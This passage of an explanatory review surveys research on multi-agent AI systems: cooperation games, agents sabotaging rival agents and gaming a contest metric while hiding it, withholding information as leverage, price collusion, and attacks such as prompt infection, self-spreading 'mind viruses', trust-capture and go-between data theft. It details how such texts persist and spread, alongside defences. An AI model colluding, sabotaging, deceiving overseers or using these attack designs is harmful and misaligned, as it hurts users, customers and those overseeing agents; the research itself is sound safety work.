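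An equal share of the target is 20 units. When *p* is 0.2, each agent keeps 20 if everyone pays that share, but expects to keep 0.8 × 40 = 32 if no one pays. Paying is better for the group only when *p* is above one half, and when *p* is zero every unit paid is wasted.

In groups made up of one model, four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk. When asked separately, several correctly identified which policy earned more at each level of risk, but they still paid the same amount. When the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered, most of the models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk. Running the game only at high risk would have made the models seem to respond sensibly to danger.

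This habit can easily fail when other agents behave differently. If one agent skips the last round and the rest pay exactly their share, the pool stops at 118 and the whole group fails. Within any one group, the agent that pays least earns most, so Huynh and colleagues found that, in a population of six, copying high earners favoured the model that paid least. In a population of 30 whose members mixed at random, it favoured a model that paid exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategies similarly did well because they often met one another.

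### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested agents that, unlike those in a social dilemma, had no reason to be selfish. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. Agents could request and send pieces for free, a sender kept its own copy, and the instructions told everyone to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

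To find out why models fell short of this, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests and the agents only had to respond. In the other, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | Software makes the requests | Software does the sharing |
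|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when software shared the information for it, so its failures came mostly from lack of ability. OpenAI's o3 could do the work but didn't share information. Nearly 40% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, although the game had no trading. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, almost tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions to ask, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

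Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category as o3, but the case for o3-mini is less convincing. It answered about 95% of requests in normal play, yet its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests. A willing agent shouldn't become less productive when software does half of its work. The large number of automatic requests may have changed the agents' behaviour in some other way, so this test doesn't cleanly separate unwillingness from confusion.

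### The turf war

Games have fixed moves, so an agent can be selfish in them but can't sabotage anyone's computer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that gave agents far more freedom. One recreated a problem the company had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different new programming language, and the instructions didn't mention the other two agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), but the program was stored on a fourth. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

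The agents kept interfering with each other's work, and agents running on every model tested soon took the interference to be deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs. Some deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

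Each agent had a harmless task, but the tasks conflicted. Nobody had asked for an attack or hidden a malicious instruction. Lack of information made the conflict worse, much as it does in Clifton's account of war, because the agents mistook conflicting orders for hostility. Learning the truth couldn't resolve the conflict alone, since the program could end up in only one language and at least two agents had to yield.

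Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way out; and unresolved. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unresolved, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained the conflicting orders and asked for a person to step in.

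The 98% figure describes only how runs ended. The Mythos models often locked out the others before reversing this and making peace. In a working company, customers could lose service during the lockout, and a later apology would not undo that harm.

A truce between agents can also disregard what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest comparing how fast the program ran in each language. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, proposed measures that would look neutral but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

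Some user had to be disappointed, and a contest does less damage than endless sabotage. But the users might not have cared about speed. A company might want TypeScript because its staff can maintain it. When agents stop and ask, the people responsible can weigh such reasons. The contest settled the question without them, under a rule that the eventual winner had helped choose. Anthropic's classification counts both stopping to ask and holding a contest as truces, so a rising truce rate doesn't show that users are keeping control.

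### Copies that all make the same choice

Several of Anthropic's other experiments went wrong because the agents were too alike. In one, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. The duplicate names were harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared system. When agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, which made sense for one agent but was useless once they all did it. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

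Evidence also counts against the hope that near-copies would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In Anthropic's repeated version, the agents could talk to each other and all settled on the same strategy, but it had them all defect at the same moment, which sharply reduced everyone's reward. Similar agents are likely to make the same choice, but that choice may be a bad one. Similarity can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense, as when Anthropic's pricing agents colluded to keep prices up.

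### Sharing out the work

Cooperation went better when the agents could mostly work separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, other agents worked alone, searching assigned parts of the code.

With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the researchers had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so most of the swarm's apparent advantage may have come from being free to search elsewhere.

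The swarm's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they still found some that the other method missed. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would do well to use both.

Work that depends on other agents' work is harder. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms got only a general instruction to form teams, some got a list of roles, and some had a chief executive handing out assignments. How the swarms were organised made little difference, and all the games were bad.

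Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but made conflicting changes and then abandoned most of them. In swarms of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high completion rate while also sharing a good deal of work. Counting completed changes alone would therefore overstate how well Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents worked together.

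### Whether cooperation rises with capability

More capable models do better when the difficulty lies in understanding the situation. The strongest models in GovSim lasted longest, apparently because they could predict the effects of overfishing. Newer Claude models reached more truces, and Anthropic found them better at identifying which of several sources was lying. But newer models differ in training as well as ability, and more capable models don't always cooperate better. Sonnet 5 shared work better than Mythos Preview, and the Mythos models' skill also made them quicker to take control by force. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence.

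Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between general capability and group performance, with a correlation of 0.16. This is weak evidence because it rests on only eight models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. Within one model family, o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as the more capable o3, but this shows only that greater capability doesn't guarantee better teamwork.

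Affonso's comparisons across generations are more informative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends. Affonso also suggests that cooperation increases with ability among Claude models, because the leading ones cooperated about 70% of the time and the cheaper Haiku models about 40%. But the two groups faced different opponents, which could account for some of the gap.

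How much a model cooperated correlated more strongly with which company trained it than with its size, generation or reasoning ability. Instructions and payoffs matter too, as the bonus for o3 and the contracts in CoopEval showed. So a business that switches its purchasing agent to a newer model can't assume the agent will treat suppliers as it did before, even if the new model scores higher on every standard test.

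## Instructions that spread from agent to agent, from 2024

The agents in those games influenced only the partners they dealt with directly. An agent that stores what it reads and passes it on can also influence agents it never interacts with. Since 2024, researchers have shown, mostly in simulations, that a single text can spread through a group of such agents. How far the text spreads depends on the model, the instructions it contains and how the agents are connected.

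### Prompt infection

In many teams of agents, only one agent reads outside material such as emails and web pages. An ordinary prompt injection may fool that agent without reaching the others, which may have powers more useful to an attacker, such as access to a customer database. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, reached the other agents by instructing each agent to copy the injected text into its own output.

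The text also included instructions for the agents to drop their original jobs, a task suited to each agent's tools, and a running note where they could add what they found. Stealing data required taking over at least three agents. One read the planted document, another added private records to the note, and a third wrote code to send the note to the attacker.

Lee and Tiwari tested teams of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, text without the copying instruction often failed to get past the second agent. Self-copying text spread further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when the agents shared their full history, because it stopped spreading if a single agent failed to copy it.

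GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attacks but more dangerous when an attack succeeded. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored it, while GPT-3.5 had more often followed the instructions incorrectly.

Simple defences did little on their own. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it cut the success rate by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari changed the attack to neutralise the symbol. Using the label and the symbol together stopped every attack. But Lee and Tiwari wrote these attacks by hand, and they warn that attacks generated by an algorithm can get past such defences.

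### When spread grows and when it dies out

Whether a text spreads widely depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R:

R = contacts × chance of passing the text on × chance that the recipient adopts it

Suppose an infected agent meets 10 others and passes the text to half of them, and 40% of the recipients adopt it. Then R = 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. On average, one infected agent infects two more, those two infect four, and the tenth round adds 1,024. Still, if each contact independently has a 20% chance of infection, the outbreak has about a 16% chance of dying out by luck.

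Now suppose the agent passes the text to only 10% of its contacts, and only 10% of recipients adopt it. R falls to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the average total, including the first agent, is:

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1

So a defence doesn't have to be perfect. In the first example, cutting the adoption rate from 40% to below 20% would bring R below 1 and end the outbreak.

The chances also multiply along a chain. Suppose an attacker can reach only a company's reception agent, which talks to its accounting agent, and each contact has a 20% chance of infection. The text then has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of infecting the accounting agent. So a text that would spread widely through an open network can be unlikely to reach one particular agent behind several others.

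R also falls as fewer uninfected agents remain. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in the town of 50. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as infected agents more often met others that already had the text.

This spread depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average rating of 1.94 out of 10, so the agents stopped recalling the text and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a request for the top rating to the text, GPT-4o gave it a 10 every time, and the infection took over the town.

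### Mind viruses in a team of coding agents

Lee and Tiwari's text worked as a disguised command. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that spread through open persuasion. A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on to others.

In their first experiment, six agents had 30 turns each. Five worked on a shared coding project. The sixth had the virus in its system prompt and could only send messages. It could message all five other agents in one network, but only one of them in the second network, and that agent could then message the rest.

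The researchers tried two fairly harmless causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of a particular country and the supremacy of AI over humans. They couldn't predict which wording would spread, so they used an evolutionary method. In each generation, a language model rewrote the texts, and the researchers measured how well each version spread and kept the best ones for the next. They typically ran nine generations.

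At the end, the researchers told each agent that its context was about to be wiped and gave it a last chance to write in its memory file. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3, and the agent counted as infected only if the file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the cause. This test is strict, since an agent could spend the whole session on the cause and still not count as infected if it wrote nothing down.

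The AI welfare virus took hold in every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which never wrote it to memory, apparently because it lacked the ability. The AI supremacy virus spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist harmful viruses better. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper models, so safety training may matter more than capability.

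Few agents became infected in the network where the virus had to pass through a go-between, as would be expected when the chances of success at each hop are multiplied. The researchers had also evolved these texts in the fully connected network, where a virus could succeed without a second hop.

Even a harmless cause could disrupt the agents' work. In one run, Haiku agents left their coding project and began designing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents infected with AI supremacy wrote programs that copied its slogans into other files, and changed the computer's start-up settings so that the slogans would reappear. In one of 20 runs, they also probed the cloud system that hosted them.

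Infected agents often plotted against agents that hadn't joined them. One called another agent hostile and asked an ally to help lock down the code. The infected agents cooperated closely, but against the interests of the user and of any agent still doing its assigned work.

### Long chains of strangers

Papadopoulos and colleagues next tested whether a virus could survive many hops between agents that met only briefly. Each agent had its own simulated computer with a memory file and a "soul" file, whose contents went into its system prompt each time it started. The popular agent software OpenClaw uses a similar arrangement. An infected agent and a clean one talked for ten turns each, and then the software erased the conversation. If the clean agent's files now carried the virus, that agent went on to meet new ones.

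If each meeting has a probability *p* of infection, the virus tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* clean ones, which is when R is above 1.

In one set of tests, four viruses each made agents take a different action: leave an advert for a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly alter the user's code files, delete the user's files, or install a program from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. The table shows what happened when an infected agent met a clean one.

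| Where the virus was stored | Share of newly infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed because the infected agent didn't spread it | Failed because the next agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's soul file, by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The virus spreads to a growing number of agents if each infected agent meets two clean ones at a 55% infection rate, or six at a 17% rate. Agents that had the virus only in files other than their system prompts often missed it or dismissed it when they next started up. Preventing agents from editing their own system prompts would therefore keep the virus out of the place where it persists most reliably.

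Ideas were harder to preserve than actions as texts passed from agent to agent. One text began by claiming that agents owed their existence to American technology. After several more passes, agents were telling each other that they depended on a common type of computer chip and the Linux operating system. The new version spread just as well but had lost the political message. The texts that kept their meaning best told agents to copy them word for word.

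Copying errors can also help a virus. The researchers ran the four action viruses through 20 hops, and some of the surviving versions infected agents more often than the originals. Successful changes included softer wording and a growing list of agents that had supposedly endorsed the text. The researchers erased every file except the soul file between hops to make the changes easier to track, so the same might not happen in ordinary use.

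A model's resistance to one virus did not reliably predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 to the action viruses. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to both. Even when the researchers put a virus in its soul file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent.

Agents with an empty soul file caught the viruses more easily. Having a task gave some protection, mainly because infected agents worked on the task instead of spreading the virus. Agents also acted more cautiously when the researchers told them they were meeting others through a social network.

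The most effective protection was a short warning in the system prompt that described mind viruses and told agents to refuse any request to do something and then pass it on. This stopped all four action viruses. The researchers then evolved new texts for 15 generations to get past the warning, but none of the more than 150 they tried on Haiku 4.5 spread beyond one hop. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its soul file.

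The warning is hard to evade because these viruses must contain an instruction to pass them on, which makes them recognizable. A jailbreak that made the agent ignore its system prompt might still work. Warnings could also make agents less cooperative, since honest colleagues often need them to pass things on.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for mind viruses in 1.4 million posts made from the site's launch until 18 March 2026. They removed a spam campaign that made up half the posts, filtered the rest by keyword, and had a language model check the remaining 35,000 or so. They found about 2,000 posts in which about 400 authors tried to start something like a mind virus.

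Several of these attempts looked successful because similar posts kept appearing. In the most prominent case, an account posted a request for agents to write in a particular forum, save the request in memory and include it in all their future posts. Seven accounts with nearly identical posting schedules wrote most of the posts that followed. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

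That is what the branching model predicts when R is below 1. With an R of 0.1, every 100 agents that a spammer infects directly lead to only about 11 more, so the posts can continue while the spammer is active but will end soon after the spammer stops.

The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents. Posts about it continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, who may have helped spread it. The search would have missed viruses that used subtler language, so it doesn't prove that none spread.

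The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to evolve a virus that could spread through its posts. Some posts infected the agents that read them, but when those agents wrote posts of their own, the message got mixed with everything else they had read. No virus reached a second agent this way. The researchers had some success only when they combined a virus with ordinary malware that rewrote the soul file directly. This combination had about a 60% chance of spreading one hop among Gemini 3 Flash agents.

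### A limited risk that could grow

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They are expensive to develop, often fail on other models, and are easy to block with a warning. Developers' work against jailbreaks also protects against harmful viruses. Attackers usually have simpler options. Where agents share a computer, taking over one may be enough, and on a social network an attacker can flood the site with posts.

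Several of these protections could weaken. As companies adopt more specialised agents, an attacker may have to go through other agents to reach the one with valuable permissions. Agents that belong to several networks could carry a virus from one to another. A widespread virus would also be hard to remove, because any infected agent missed in the clean-up could restart the outbreak.

The evolutionary method was fairly basic, so a better one might produce more effective viruses. Most of the experiments used Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because they were easier to infect, and the agents had little else in their files to distract them. It isn't known whether newer models' ability to persuade other agents will improve faster than their ability to resist persuasion. The rule-breaking among the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that ideas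 can also spread between agents without anyone designing them to.

### Microsoft's test on a working network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been interacting for weeks. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 variants, and each acted for a person. They could post in a forum, send private messages, make payments and trade.

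In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message that presented the theft of private data as a relay game. The agent was to send back its owner's wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits. The attack used over 100 language model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

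Each agent forwarded the message to just one other, so R could not exceed 1, and the message circulated without multiplying. The test still shows that agents can readily comply with each other's requests against their owners' interests. But six agents and one reported run are too few to show how often such an attack would succeed.

In another attack, the researchers turned the agents against a member of the group. They got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. An agent that called the discussion a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never wrote in the thread, and nothing in the posts pointed to them.

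Checking a claim with others didn't always protect an agent. In an attack that Microsoft Research calls "trust capture", an attacker set up three accounts with official-sounding names. The attacker used each account to contact the victim about the same invented audit and suggest confirming it with the other two. In its reply, one victim named five agents it had been messaging and summarized those private conversations. Another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt.

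Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose an honest auditor would mistakenly confirm a false claim 10% of the time. Three independent auditors would all do so only 0.1% of the time, but if one attacker runs all three accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than one account's confirmation. Some agents recognised this and refused. Microsoft Research doesn't report what proportion complied and what proportion refused.

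The attacker could also stay hidden by using an innocent agent as a go-between. In one test, the attacker asked an agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another agent and report back. The go-between turned this short request into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the target revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. Nothing in the two agents' conversation showed that the attacker was involved, and neither agent's owner knew what had happened.

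To the go-between, this looked like ordinary cooperation. An agent that sees only its own messages cannot reliably tell whether it is helping another agent or passing along an attack. The platform's operator can tell by tracing messages across the network, so Microsoft Research recommends keeping records of who sent what to whom. It also suggests limiting how many times agents can forward a message and quarantining suspected outbreaks.

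Protective ideas spread through the network too. After the attacks prompted a discussion, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The researchers didn't test how much of the improvement came from the manifesto.

### Influence through text that looks unrelated

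A warning about suspicious requests may not help if the text contains no request. Models can pick up preferences from material that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, if a developer tells one model to love cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, and trains a second model on those numbers, the second model can come to prefer cats too. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same original, but it can also occur between different models.

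In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar influence could spread through conversation alone, without any training. They used six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. First they tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those that most increased the model's preference for a particular animal. For example, telling the model to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

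The researchers then told the first agent to favour one of these numbers and to spread its enthusiasm. Each agent talked to the next in line, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They threw out the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

Talking about any number can change a model's answers, so the fairest comparison is with numbers picked at random. On average, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often with the selected numbers as with random ones. For the third agent the ratio was 5, and for the sixth it was about 2. Across all ten animals, the sixth agent's average ratio ranged from 1.0 to 2.1, and the difference was statistically significant for only three animals. Weckbecker and colleagues also report increases of up to 437 times for the sixth agent, but those are relative to a model that had no prior conversation.

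The effect on honesty was much smaller. The researchers chose ten numbers that made the model more truthful and ten that made it less so, then had three agents talk and answer 684 questions about common misconceptions. The third agent got 74.2% right on average with the truthful numbers and 73.8% with the deceitful ones, a difference of about three questions. The model got 78.7% right without any conversation, so most of the loss came from having the conversation, whichever kind of number it was about. *Thought Virus* originally referred to "viral misalignment" in its subtitle, but the version at the machine-learning conference ICML refers only to spreading biases, which fits the evidence better.

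This method is hard to filter out, because the messages never mention the lion and the exact wording doesn't matter. But a monitor could notice the agents discussing their fondness for a number. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so a team of different models should be harder to influence than a team of copies of one model. The related training effect is unreliable too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a preference set by a prompt was passed on to a meaningful extent in only one of the four models tested.

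Mind viruses spread best in the fully connected team, but *Corrupting Ties* (2026) reports that dense connections between agents limited the spread of a more ordinary bias planted in one of them. This may be because a mind virus needs only one persuasive message to get through, while an agent making a decision can weigh one biased agent's view against those of several unbiased agents. The bias spread much further from an agent at the centre of a star-shaped network than from one at the edge, so an agent that coordinates many others needs the most protection.

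## AI systems that collude or protect each other, from 2024

Most of the texts in those experiments spread because a researcher had written or planted them. Agents can also end up acting together against people when nobody has planted anything, sometimes without exchanging messages. Researchers have studied this most closely in agents that set prices for rival firms and keep those prices high, and in agents that protect another AI from a shutdown that their own work should trigger.

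### Why sellers gain by not competing

Economists often study pricing with the Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 100 customers a day each buy one unit if the lowest price is no higher than 20. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers.

If both sellers charge 20, each sells 50 units and earns 500. But a seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 100 customers and earns 900. The other seller then gains by charging 18, and the cuts continue until the price is barely above 10 and neither seller earns much.

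If the sellers agree on a price floor of 15, each sells 50 units at a margin of 5 and earns 250 a day. The 500 they earn together comes from the customers, who would otherwise have paid about 10 a unit. In a real market, some people would also stop buying at the higher price, so customers would lose more than the sellers gained.

Each seller is tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A seller that charges 14 takes the whole market and earns 400 for one day. If its rival then cuts its price to cost for good, the cheat earns nothing afterwards. If *d* is the chance that another day follows each one, keeping to the floor is at least as good as cheating when:

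250/(1 − *d*) ≥ 400

So *d* has to be at least 0.375. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the 500. For *n* sellers the condition is *d* ≥ 1 − 1.25/*n*, or about 0.84 for eight sellers, so a floor is harder to keep but still possible.

Sellers can collude without talking to each other. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, for instance through a side channel, from tacit collusion, in which sellers rely only on public information such as prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simple learning programs had already learned to charge high prices without communicating. They punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to cooperation. But such programs need long and costly training, which left doubts about whether firms would use them.

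### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. The products differed, so the seller with the higher price kept some customers, and prices would stay above cost even under full competition. In each round, an agent received its cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round.

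Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention retaliation or cooperation, or tell the agent that its competitor was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level.

One version of the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The other repeated that the agent should protect profits. This second version led to much higher prices, and to profits close to what a single owner of both firms could earn. When asked, the agents given this version also confirmed that lower prices sell more. A firm could therefore raise its customers' prices by using a harmless-looking phrase, without intending to collude.

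Fish and colleagues looked in the agents' notes for the cause of the high prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. The agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worry about price wars can keep prices up, although it doesn't explain how the model's training produced the worry. In the 2026 version of their paper, the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

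Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Equal prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same. The important measure is how far the shared price stays above cost. Still, banning private messages between pricing agents is unlikely to be enough, because Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high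 without such messages.

### What breaks price collusion

Both of those experiments used near-identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents one feature at a time. Most of the agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told "patient" agents to consider profits over a long period and short-sighted agents to consider only the near future.

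| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion because the agents could no longer rely on each other to notice and punish a price cut. Differences in ability did not weaken it, as the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Prices may therefore stay high even when sellers use different models, if those models have similar goals and data.

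The failure with five sellers seems to conflict with Anthropic's results for groups of up to eight. The two sets of agents ran on different models, and some of Anthropic's could make explicit agreements, which should make a price floor easier to keep. Testing both sets under the same rules would show whether the models or the rules explain the different results.

The software around a model can also affect whether agents keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied agents selling identical products, a setting in which ordinary learning programs usually end up competing. Language-model agents that saw the full record of past prices and chose a price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and every so often chose probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive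 level when they played each other.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents of different designs, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. The researchers avoid calling such results "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning, but customers overpay whatever the results are called. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions could miss the problem.

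Collusion can also outlast the incentive that started it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun colluding for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. When one agent was replaced, the remaining agent kept colluding, and newcomers joined in if the reward was still available. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't. A firm that replaces a misbehaving agent may therefore also have to clear the memory of the agents that worked with it.

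### Colluding without loyalty

AI agents can keep prices high together without treating each other well. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models run simulated vending-machine businesses. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in this test in February 2026 and later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

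A later version had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance.

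Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination, including proposals for price floors and for dividing up the products. It also abandoned the other sellers more often than they abandoned it. Coordination and betrayal both make sense for an agent that pursues only its own profit. Ignorance of the law can't explain Opus 5's behaviour, and neither can goodwill towards the other sellers.

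### Measuring collusion inside a team

Agents on a team are supposed to share a goal, but when they collude, some of them serve themselves at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure this. The agents divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings, or moved patients and supplies between hospital departments. Each job had an exact scoring rule, so the researchers could calculate how an agent would have done if it alone had chosen differently.

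An agent's regret is the number of points it missed in this way. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's average regret. If the two colluding agents could each have gained 1 more point by choosing differently, and the other four could each have gained 3, the advantage is 3 − 1 = 2. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

Each measure can miss what the other detects, because a pair may take the best tasks without saying anything suspicious, or may plot openly and gain nothing. Nakamura and colleagues call open plotting without gain "collusion on paper".

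The study tested 19 models by giving two members of each team a private channel. In one condition, the two had ordinary instructions. In the other, they had instructions to maximise their own combined reward. The table compares both conditions with teams that had only a public channel.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained any advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
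| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given only a secret channel. The first column is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference, each model would have a roughly even chance of showing a small advantage, and 11 or more of the 19 would show one about 32% of the time. Chance would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the instruction to favour the pair very probably had an effect.

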